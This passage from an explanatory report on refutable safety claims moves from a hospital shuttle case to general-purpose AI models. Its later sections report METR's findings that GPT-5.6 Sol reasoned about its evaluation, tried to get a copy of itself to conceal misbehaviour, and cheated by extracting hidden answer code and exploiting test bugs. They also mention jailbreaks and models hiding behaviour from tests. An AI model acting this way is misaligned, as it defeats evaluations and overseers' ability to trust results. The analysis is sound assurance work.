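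The logic is correct, but people can agree in advance which results they will treat as a refutation. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science needs such decisions. In passages that Ondráček (2021) quotes in lecture slides, Popper observes that people can protect any theory from criticism, and that the only way to prevent this is to decide not to do it.

The hospital can calculate how different rules would work for the shuttles' limit of 2 injury events per million kilometres. Shuttles exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.88 injury events a year. The table compares them with shuttles that cause three times as many.

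| The hospital withdraws the claim after | Chance of withdrawal in a year if the rate is exactly 2 | Chance of withdrawal in a year if the rate is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 injury events | 22% | 74% |
| 3 injury events | 6% | 49% |
| 4 injury events | 1% | 27% |

No rule avoids both kinds of mistake. If the hospital sets the threshold at three events, it will seldom withdraw a true claim, but it will miss about half of the services that are three times as dangerous as it claimed. The board may prefer two events if false alarms are easy to investigate and missing a dangerous service would do serious harm. It has to choose before the shuttles start running, since anyone who already knows that there were three events can set the threshold at four and keep the claim.

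The rule also has to state the period it covers. If the hospital applies the three-event rule separately every year, a service exactly at the limit has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten years. A higher yearly threshold would make this less likely, but more unsafe services would pass. Someone outside the shuttle team, such as the hospital's emergency department, should count the injuries, because the team could otherwise meet the limit by recording fewer of them.

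### Excuses and legitimate revisions

When the third injury event occurs, the team may look for a reason not to count it. According to Popper, a change that serves only to rescue a theory from refutation does so "at the price of destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status". *The Hypothesis that Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) quotes this passage and examines such changes in parapsychology, astrology and magic.

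Boudry and his colleague Johan Braeckman distinguished two ways in which beliefs become invulnerable. An "immunizing strategy" is an argument that a defender brings in from outside the belief system to deflect evidence. An "epistemic defence mechanism" has the same effect but is built into the system. If the hospital's team blames a passenger for falling, without evidence that the passenger did anything wrong, it is using an immunizing strategy. If it defined the shuttles' operating conditions from the start as those in which they injure nobody, it has built in a defence mechanism. Neither requires dishonesty, and Boudry warns against assuming that believers planned their defences.

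But people who reject every revision will also reject good ones. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and conditions, any of which might be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed another planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but soon dropped it, mainly because nobody could explain why observers couldn't see it.

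Boudry's test is whether anything limits the use of the excuse. Parapsychologists have suggested that sceptical observers disturb psychic powers, which would explain away almost any failed experiment. An excuse may also be used only after failures, as when an astrologer brings up the moment of conception if a prediction from the birth date fails but never if it succeeds.

Suppose two of the three shuttle injuries happened in snow, and the team proposes to exclude snow from the claim. The revision is legitimate if the hospital stops running the shuttles in snow, removes both the injuries and the kilometres driven in snow from the record, and predicts that the rate on other days will stay below 2, which next year's record could refute. The exclusion is an excuse if the shuttles keep running in snow, or if the team removes the injuries but keeps the kilometres. *Guarantees in Security*, a 2024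 paper on computer security, likewise recommends developing claims through counterexamples, which requires people to acknowledge a counterexample before they revise the claim.

### Why nobody can refute a claim of necessity

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) analyses a related problem in computer security. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a later attack may succeed. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, since that would require showing that some system is secure without it.

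Unlike the claim that X is necessary, the claim that X is sufficient can be refuted by one successful attack on a system with X. But people easily mistake a sufficient measure for a necessary one. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from exposing the others. If security experts treat it as necessary, a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. New attacks can give experts a reason to add a measure, but no possible observation gives them a reason to remove one, so useless measures accumulate.

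A supplier might make a similar claim in a safety case, telling the hospital that no automated shuttle is safe without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. If "safe" means that an accident will never happen, the hospital cannot refute this, because a fleet without lidar could always have an accident next year. If it means no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres, the hospital could point to a comparable fleet that has driven 1.5 million km without lidar and without injuring anyone, which is strong evidence against the claim. Stating a rate therefore makes it possible to refute exaggerated demands for safety measures as well as exaggerated claims of safety.

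The definition has to refer to what happens to people. Herley notes that experts could define a secure password as one that withstands many guesses and then prove that longer passwords are more secure, but this would not show that people who use longer passwords suffer fewer break-ins. Similarly, the hospital could define a safe shuttle as one with lidar, but this would not show that shuttles with lidar injure fewer people.

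A useful measure may make no visible difference for a long time. Herley's example is a lifeboat, which makes no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. A claim that such a measure improves safety becomes testable if it specifies when the measure should make a difference. The hospital cannot judge an emergency stop by counting injuries on days when nobody steps in front of a shuttle, but it can send a dummy into the shuttle's path with the system on and off.

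### Six ways to protect a safety claim from evidence

A lack of evidence of harm supports a safety claim only if somebody looked for the harm in a way that would probably have found it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone battery that someone assumes is healthy because it has never had a fault. The same reasoning undermined the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A fire destroyed one over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board.

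A crash with an inattentive driver would not refute a claim that Tesla's Autopilot is safe when used as intended, because Tesla says the system is for fully attentive drivers. In December 2023, the company recalled about two million cars in the United States because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A condition about use is reasonable if the safety case also shows how often people will follow it.

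An accident that involves operator error can still refute a claim about the system, particularly if the system made the error likely or its consequences severe. In 1986, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying on Soviet accounts, blamed the Chernobyl disaster mainly on the operators. In 1992 it revised its analysis and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them.

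**Counting good and bad results as support.** Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the O-ring seals on several space shuttle flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, criticised NASA for treating this damage as proof of a safety margin. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials inferred a "safety factor of three", although the design did not allow for any erosion. If officials take an undamaged seal as evidence that the design works and a damaged one as evidence that it has a margin, inspecting the seals cannot count against the claim that the design is safe.

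**Leaving the duration open.** Herley points out that if a claim says something will happen but gives no date, the fact that it hasn't happened yet never refutes it. He had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but anyone who predicts that an attacker will eventually guess it can still say "not yet". A hospital's promise that its shuttles will become safer than the minibuses "as the software improves" would be irrefutable for the same reason.

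Some claims depend on conditions that nobody can test. Security advice may apply "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", so if an attack fails, a defender of the advice can always say the attacker was not motivated enough. Similarly, if a safety case claims that an AI model would be safe "even if misaligned", it is unclear how anyone could create that condition in a test.

The table shows how the hospital could replace each kind of wording with something that its own records or tests could refute.

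| Protected wording | Wording that evidence can count against |
|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that the ramps cause falls." | "Staff watched 2,000 boardings and recorded no falls on the ramps." |
| "The shuttles are safe when passengers hold the rail." | "At least 95 per cent of standing passengers hold the rail, and the injury limit also covers those who do not." |
| "The injury was due to passenger error." | "The injury counts towards the limit, whatever the passenger did." |
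| "Early braking shows caution, and late braking shows confidence." | "In each staged test, the shuttle stops between 2 and 5 metres from the dummy." |
| "The shuttles will become safer than the minibuses." | "By 1 March 2028, the shuttles will cause fewer injury events per million kilometres than the minibuses did." |
| "The shuttles resist any realistic attack." | "Three professional testers with two weeks and full technical documents cannot take control of a shuttle." |

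The authors can still choose easy tests or generous limits, but a reviewer will be able to see that they have done so.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

An author who makes one of these moves may sincerely believe that the system is safe. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to neglect evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises three criticisms of safety cases from Leveson's 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*: they encourage confirmation bias by presuming that the system is safe, authors often write them after the design is finished, and the work becomes a paperwork exercise.

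Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

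Leveson also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson calls this a bold statement and says it drew much of the attention her paper received. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulation. A fairer test would compare similar operations under different rules, or the same operations before and after the rules changed.

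Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). They reject the premise that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. A correspondent in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, saw no systematic bias in practice, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases.

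The same thread (2014) contains a more precise version of Leveson's charge: people wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe more often when they rely on a safety case than when they have to apply specific precautions and tick them off. Evidence could refute this version, but someone would have to count the systems that each approach wrongly accepted. Neither one practitioner's experience nor a single disaster such as the Nimrod can provide that count. The thread also warns against assuming that a system with a poor safety argument is unsafe.

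Prescriptive rules don't remove confirmation bias either, since an inspector who expects a familiar vehicle to pass can tick a box without looking closely. But the top claim of a safety case gives its authors a conclusion to defend from the start, so they also need a procedure that makes them look for evidence against it.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an injury rate above the limit. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the support for a claim doesn't establish it, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the trial took place entirely on dry roads, it doesn't show that the shuttles are safe in the rain.

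Hawkins proposes that authors look for defeaters whenever they divide a claim into subclaims, instead of leaving this to reviewers at the end. He illustrates this with a simplified safety case for an insulin pump. Its top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", meaning that users follow the guide and that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The first draft addresses three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

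The paper then identifies four problems that could make this part of the argument fail: the factory's pumps may differ from the design document, someone may modify a pump, hospital staff may not follow the guide, and the list of hazards may be incomplete. It also cites a report of patients who had allergic reactions to a pump's materials, which is direct evidence of a missing hazard.

Hawkins gives authors five ways to respond to a challenge. They can refute it, change the system or the argument, add reasons for confidence, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for the problem in use. In the example, tests show that users cannot tamper with the pump, which refutes the second challenge. Training and independent audits address the third. To address the incomplete hazard list, the authors examine how they identified hazards and create a way for users to report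 new ones. They also add allergic reactions to the list and write a new subclaim about them.

The team is right to add the hazard, but updating the list after every surprise could protect the claim from refutation, because the team can say each time that the list is now complete. The missed allergy is also evidence against the method that produced the list. To keep the claim open to refutation, the team could state how many new hazards in a year would make it withdraw the claim that its method is adequate.

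Reviewers can use the probability ratio from Assurance 2.0 to judge how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, that puts the same comparison on a fixed scale. For evidence e and claim c, it is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A confirmation measure scores evidence from −1 to 1, and evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false scores 0. If a claim puts the rate at 0.001 fatal accidents a year and the only alternative is 0.05, a fatal accident in the first two years scores −0.96, while two years without one score only 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect reviewers to put numbers on most evidence, but a rough comparison still helps. They describe a team that had checked its test oracle, the means of deciding whether software has passed a test,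 against an earlier version of the system. The requirements had since changed, and the oracle's good performance on the old version did not show whether it could judge the changed requirements, so the evidence had no weight.

### Eliminative argumentation and counter-cases

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim mainly by identifying and removing reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, rather than by accumulating favourable results. The Assurance 2.0 method supports this with "exact" defeaters, which negate a claim so that authors can try to refute the negation.

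For the claim that a shuttle always stops when it has a fault, the exact defeater is that some fault leaves it moving. The team divides the possible faults into those in the brakes, power supply, sensors and software, and tries to show that none of them can leave the shuttle moving. If it succeeds for all four groups, and the groups cover every fault, the claim follows. If it succeeds for only three, it cannot claim to be 75 per cent confident, because one fault in the fourth group, such as a software crash that leaves the motor running, would make the claim false.

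Other defeaters are exploratory and express a doubt without exactly negating the claim. Assurance 2.0 requires authors eventually to refute each one or accept it as a residual risk. Authors could abuse the second option by labelling every awkward doubt a residual risk, so they need to estimate the size of each risk they accept. For example, the shuttles that stop in the ambulance bay would exceed the hospital's limit by themselves, so the team could not dismiss them as residual.

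A counter-case goes further: it is an argument that the top claim is false. The hospital could ask two engineers outside the shuttle team to make the best case that the service causes more than 2 injury events per million kilometres. Suppose they find in the trial records that attendants caught three passengers as they stumbled, a rate of 300 per million kilometres. Even if only one in 50 of these stumbles would have led to an injury, the shuttles would cause 6 injury events per million kilometres from stumbles alone.

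The counter-case does not refute the claim, because it rests on only three stumbles and a guessed figure of one in 50. It does show that the team should next find out how often passengers stumble without an attendant and how often a stumble hurts them. A team arguing only for the claim could have reported the same trial as "no injuries" and never asked either question. The engineers need time and access to the records, and the board should receive the counter-case even if the team believes it has answered it.

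Teams can start with a list of known weaknesses, or defeaters. Gohar and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of these from six safety arguments in ten papers and their own work on small drones. Its seven broad categories include logical fallacies, changes in the operating context and invalid evidence. For example, the claim that a battery is adequate for a flight fails if the wind is stronger than expected or the battery monitor is misconfigured. They acknowledge that few safety cases are public and that a list of past defeaters may miss new ones, so a team that only works through the list could become falsely confident.

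### Recording the doubts

If a team answers a doubt and then deletes it, later reviewers cannot tell whether anyone considered it. Hawkins recommends keeping the challenge and the answer but hiding them from the main diagram unless a reader asks for them. If the diagram showed them all, the argument about risk would be hard to find among dozens of settled disputes.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, based on 16 criteria they derived from 46 papers and their own experience. A card records who raised the doubt and how, which version and component it concerns, why it matters, what the team did about it, what risk remains, and what should prompt the team to revisit it. It also keeps the exchange of challenges and replies, because a rejected objection may become relevant when the system changes.

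A card about the stumbling passengers might record that two engineers found the problem in the trial records for driving software 4.2 and that it affects standing passengers. It might also record that the team has reduced the maximum braking force and that anyone who changes the braking software must reopen the question. The last entry matters most for keeping the claim refutable, because an engineer who changes the software two years later may never have heard of the stumbles.

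The cards also require a defeater to have a reason and a defined scope. Rushby has argued that a challenge with no defined scope is unfalsifiable. For example, "the shuttles might fail in some unforeseen way" could be said of any vehicle, and no test could answer it. If reviewers could block a system with such doubts, the demand for precautions would grow without limit, as Herley found with passwords. So the hospital should expect its critics to say what would answer their objection, just as they expect the hospital to say what would refute its claim.

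The evidence for the cards is still limited. Gohar and colleagues applied them to two case studies to show that they are usable, but have not yet studied whether they help other teams find more defeaters or make better decisions.

### When a claim expires or has to be withdrawn

The hospital also needs to act on defeaters that appear after the service opens. Hawkins expects authors to plan how they will detect evidence against the safety case, and notes that an operator may have to restrict or halt a system while assessing the problem. The hospital can record these decisions with the claim.

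| Event | What happens to the claim | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months pass, or the driving software changes | It expires unless the team renews it with current evidence | It continues only under a renewed claim |
| A third injury event occurs within a year | The hospital withdraws the limit of 2 per million kilometres | Attendants ride on every shuttle while the team investigates |
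| A shuttle causes a fatal accident | The hospital withdraws the limit of 0.001 a year | It stops until the board decides otherwise |
| A dangerous fault recurs after a fix | The hospital withdraws the claim that it fixed the fault | It stops until independent engineers have checked a new fix |
| The emergency department sends no injury data for three months | Those months do not count as evidence for the claim | It continues for one more month while the hospital restores the reports |

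A claim can expire without being false. It expires because its evidence no longer describes the current system. When the hospital withdraws a claim, it acknowledges that the evidence now counts against the claim. The final row prevents missing data from being mistaken for a good result.

The hospital may still want to run the shuttles after withdrawing the claim, and that may be reasonable if patients have no other way to cross the campus. But it then has to openly make a weaker claim. After three injury events in 438,000 km, the lowest limit the record supports with 95 per cent confidence is about 18 injury events per million kilometres, nine times the original. The board would have to decide whether patients should ride in the shuttles under that limit.

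## Stating a claim about an AI system with no specified function

Every claim about the shuttles relied on their function, which is to carry people around a campus. The model behind the chatbot in the hospital's shuttle app, here called Model M, has no such specified function. It also answers legal questions, writes code and helps novelists with plots, and its supplier may describe it only as "general-purpose". If the supplier claims that "Model M is acceptably safe", the seven questions used to repair the shuttle claim are much harder to answer.

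### What an intended function contributes

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends the top claim that a system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. This claim has no definite meaning until someone has specified the scope and the outcomes.

Habli and colleagues give an example of an AI system with a specified function: a neural network on a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts a ground station. Because the engineers know what the network is for, they can work out that it might fail by missing a fire or by sending firefighters to one that does not exist. They therefore require the service to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours and identify 95 per cent of the active fires in the satellite's images. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing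 service, which averages 52 a month. The specified function also limits what the engineers need to consider. Only the region under the satellite matters, and they can ignore failures at unrelated tasks, such as reading X-rays.

A known function also lets engineers count failures and reduce them. Another system in the same paper recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, for whom a sudden change of dose can be dangerous. Its developers defined a sudden change and found that 35 per cent of the model's recommendations met the definition, compared with 3 per cent of clinicians' decisions for the same patients. After they changed the training, the model's figure fell to 8 per cent. A claim that the model makes sudden changes no more often than clinicians would still be false.

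### What is missing for Model M

If M invents a bus stop, it has failed a patient who wants directions, but not a novelist who wants a fictional setting. There is also no natural unit for measuring its failure rate. The shuttles' injuries can be counted per kilometre, but counting M's failures per conversation would treat a joke and a question about an overdose as equal exposure to risk.

"Working properly" is hard to define even for systems with a purpose. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who discuss the dangers of AI often assume that the systems work. They examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI failure reportedly caused harm. One example is a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud.

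"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" considers three definitions of functionality and finds each inadequate. "Fit for its intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. "Performs as the vendor claims" fails if the vendor's specification would not solve the problem. "Meets stakeholders' expectations" is so broad that it covers most of AI ethics. The paper settles for a list of ways AI systems fail. Its cases are too old to show how well current models work, but the three definitions work even less well for a system with no specified function, because its supplier has named no intended use, can keep its performance claims modest, and serves people whose expectations conflict.

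Autonomous systems in general have a related problem, which Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020) call the semantic gap in *Mind the Gaps*. It arises when the normal conditions for fully specifying the intended functionality are absent. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, summarises it as the discrepancy between intended and specified functionality, and lists three causes: an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) illustrates the last cause with a drive from York to London. A person given that goal fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous car have to hand those decisions to a machine.

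The shuttle that stopped in the ambulance bay is an example of this gap. Nobody had told it to keep the bay clear, but everybody at the hospital would have agreed that it should. For M, there is often no shared intention to compare the specification with. Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying its purpose and context, which makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before release.

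Khlaaf (2023) considers it intractable for the supplier to assess M for every use, because there are too many applications, each with its own risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* lists 17 sample fields of application, from journalism to defence, and eight kinds of people involved, such as end users and the people whom the data describe. Combining just those two lists gives 136 situations. The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

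### Can a behaviour document serve as the specification?

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a document might seem to serve in place of a specified function, because a reviewer can count an answer that departs from it as a failure.

Khlaaf's argument suggests that this would establish something other than safety. In system safety engineering, a system requirement is what people want a system to do, while safety concerns the harm the system may cause even when it does exactly that. An automated car, for example, has a system requirement to take the correct lane before a turn and a safety requirement not to force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply when it changes lanes. Khlaaf concludes that designing a model to follow human values, usually called alignment, is a kind of system requirement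 and does not replace risk assessment.

The distinction is less clear when a behaviour document prohibits particular harms, since a prohibition can work as a safety requirement. But the document still lacks an analysis showing that its prohibitions cover the hazards of a particular use. The document's writers cannot know, for example, that one stop on the hospital's campus has no ramp. The hospital can add its own instructions about the stop, but then part of the specification comes from the hospital.

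Some rules also leave room for disagreement. Most reviewers could tell whether M had broken an invented rule such as "never give instructions for making nerve gas", but they might disagree about "weigh the user's interests against the risk to others". Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 answers and disagree about 50 of them. At least one reviewer must have marked 25 or more answers as failures, and would therefore reject a claim that M follows the document 99 per cent of the time.

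Writing down a rule for a model doesn't ensure that the model follows it. A programmer can trace a requirement to the code that carries it out, but the design of a machine-learning model, in Khlaaf's words, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Developers therefore have to test whether the model follows the rule, and a capable model may notice the test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

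METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a model follows its behaviour document only if somebody has shown that the monitoring would catch concealed departures from it. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot show this, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

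A behaviour document can still support a narrower claim, such as "version 3 of M breaks rule 12 of the June edition in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations about medicines". That claim is about conduct, and drawing a conclusion about harm from it requires a separate argument.

### Ways to narrow the claim

Without a general specification, the supplier or the hospital has to claim less. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, draws on 112 studies and sorts the claims in AI safety cases into three families. Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, outright or compared with another system. Constrained claims hold only under stated conditions. Capability-limited claims depend on the system being unable to do something, because of outside controls or the model itself. The table shortens the framework's examples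 and adds an observation that would refute each.

| Type of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | Nothing definite, until somebody defines "acceptably safe" |
| Marginal | It is at least as safe as the previous version on misuse benchmarks | A worse score than the previous version's |
| Constrained | It is safe with text from internal sources and authorised staff | Harm under those conditions, once somebody defines which harms count |
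| Envelope-constrained | It is safe within tested limits and enters a safe state outside them | A departure from the limits that the system fails to detect |
| Control-based | It cannot connect to the internet | One connection |
| Intrinsic | It cannot start a task without a human instruction | One task that it starts unasked |

The last two claims are the easiest to refute, but neither is about harm. A chatbot with no internet connection can still send a patient to the wrong stop. The framework treats the absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific subclaims, but its review found that studies often don't fully specify the acceptability criteria. For example, comparative claims often omit a numerical threshold.

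Limiting the claim to one application gives it everything that a specified function would provide. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within an "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The hospital could then claim that, in its shuttle app, M directs wheelchair users to a stop without a ramp in at most 1 in 1,000 requests for directions. Staff can check M's answers against a map.

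An application claim leaves out every other use of M, including some inside the app, since a patient can type a question about medicines into the same box. The BIG Argument, a template by Habli and colleagues, therefore requires claims about a system's safety both inside and outside its defined operating context. If one message in ten isn't about the shuttles, the hospital has to make M decline those messages or assess its answers to them. An application claim also leaves the safety assessment to the hospital, and Habli notes that organisations using a general-purpose model often lack the access needed to estimate the likelihood of harm.

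The supplier can instead make a claim about one harm that covers every user. The BIG Argument has a top claim of this kind, that the capabilities of a general-purpose model "do not cause unacceptable outcomes", and it requires safety case authors to define those outcomes. For each capability, they then argue either that the model is unable to cause the outcome or that controls reduce the risk. This approach covers criminal use, which no list of intended applications would include, but it leaves out M's ordinary mistakes, which may hurt more people.

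A claim that names a harm still needs context. Google DeepMind defines one dangerous capability, quoted by Habli and colleagues, as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means. The definition includes a type of user and a baseline, but it states no threshold for "significantly". To cause harm, the non-expert would also need malicious intent and materials, so Habli and colleagues conclude that the model cannot produce harm on its own.

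An inability claim is attractive because, if M cannot do something dangerous, its safeguards and its users' intentions no longer matter. But authors can mistake a system's refusal to do something for an inability to do it. The CSIRO framework counts both as intrinsic limits. Its sample argument includes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used", followed by the point that training makes the system refuse in tested scenarios. Refusals cannot support such a claim, since someone may reword the request or retrain the model. Habli and colleagues cite US government tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, could assist with harmful requests after "jailbreak" attacks to get round its safeguards.

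An inability claim also has to list M's tools. M may be unable to break into a computer by itself but able to do it with a code editor and internet access.

Many models have some dangerous ability, so a developer may claim instead that the ability stays below a threshold. People can check this claim if they know what the threshold measures. In one of the CSIRO framework's examples, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The claim is vague despite its exact figures, because an outsider can't tell whether 0.18 is a probability of injury, a share of failed tests or a manager's rating. Even a well-defined threshold leaves out the harm that a model can do below it, and the framework warns that thresholds are often incomplete or dependent on context.

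Conditions and an expiry date limit the claim to what its evidence supports. They matter more for M than for the shuttles because the supplier may update M without telling the hospital, and the test results for version 3 would then stop applying without anyone there noticing. The hospital could avoid this with a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the version. Some safety cases for advanced AI apply only to a "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues object to relying on final tests, and such a window also excludes any harm that M causes while the developer is using it internally. If the supplier publishes M's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, copies will keep running after the claim has expired.

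Researchers disagree about where to start. Khlaaf thinks it unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks before assessing particular uses. Habli and colleagues agree that safety depends on context, but say some abilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They think developers should show with high confidence that a model does not exhibit these behaviours, without labelling them safe or unsafe, and that somebody should assess the safety risk once the context is known. This suits the hospital's case, where only the supplier can examine M and only the hospital knows the campus. Each can support a claim of its own, but neither has the evidence for "Model M is acceptably safe".

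### From "Model M is acceptably safe" to a claim that a reviewer can test

Suppose the supplier's main worry is that M could break into computer networks, such as the one that controls the shuttles. The supplier can narrow the claim in five steps, each of which leaves out some risks.

| Rewriting | What it settles | Risks that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "M does not help anyone to break into computer networks." | The harm | Wrong directions, bad medical advice, fraud, discrimination, help with weapons |
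| 2. "M cannot break into a computer network by itself." | Inability, not refusal | Advice that helps a human attacker |
| 3. "M cannot by itself take control of any of the 20 practice networks in test suite T." | What a reviewer has to observe | Networks unlike those in the suite |
| 4. "M by itself takes control of a network in suite T in at most 1 per cent of attempts (95 per cent confidence). Any takeover counts, whatever route M used." | The limit, the confidence and the scoring rule | Attackers who can afford many attempts |
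| 5. "Until 1 October 2027, version 3 of M, with a code editor, internet access and up to 24 hours per attempt, by itself takes control of a network in suite T in at most 1 per cent of attempts (95 per cent confidence). Any takeover counts, whatever route M used." | The version, tools, effort and expiry | Later versions, retrained copies, better tools, longer attempts |

A reviewer could test the fifth version. If the attempts are independent, 299 of them without a takeover would support the 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. The reviewer should also look at each network separately, because M could succeed in a fifth of its attempts on one network and in none on the other 19, and still average 1 per cent.

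The limit may be too loose for its purpose. An attacker who can run M 100 times against a network, with a 1 per cent chance each time, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The supplier could lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, but would then need about 30,000 attempts without a takeover to support it. Whichever limit it chooses, it needs a side-claim that a model unable to take over the practice networks would also fail against real ones. The expiry date matters because that side-claim will become harder to defend as attackers' tools improve.

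The hospital's board might read the fifth version and conclude that the chatbot is safe for patients. The supplier can discourage this by publishing the right-hand column with the claim, although the column can never be complete because nobody can list everything that people will do with M. The shuttle team could write a fairly full list of what its claim left out because it knew what the shuttles would do all day. The hospital still needs its separate claim about directions.

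### Why a number needs a scoring rule

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a rule like the one in the fourth rewriting, that any takeover counts, can change a result. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time that people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

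METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules. The last column of the table applies them to an invented claim that the model's time horizon is below 40 hours, a working week.

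| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Does it support "below 40 hours"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes, but only just |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No, the interval extends far beyond 40 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | No |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Estimates above 270 hours are also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

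Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to give the model a week's programming work may reasonably count it as failure, because the company wants the work done. But a low score helps a developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so counting cheating as failure favors the developer. Finding hidden code and exploiting bugs are part of the ability to break into networks, so a reviewer should count them as successes when assessing a claim about that ability. The developer has to choose the rule in advance, as with the hospital's rule for withdrawing its claim. The claim should also specify the instructions given to the model, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

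METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible approach when a measurement fails, but METR does not say in its post what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Readers also have to rely on METR's account, because OpenAI supplied the scores and had the right to review and approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

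## Reading the safety claims AI developers have published

Model M and its supplier are invented, but real developers have published claims about the dangers of their models. Google DeepMind has published a safety case with a single top claim, while Anthropic mostly rates risks as "very low" or "low" and gives its reasons in long reports. A reviewer can apply the seven questions about missing parts to both kinds of claim, and check whether later events have provided evidence against them.

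### A claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm

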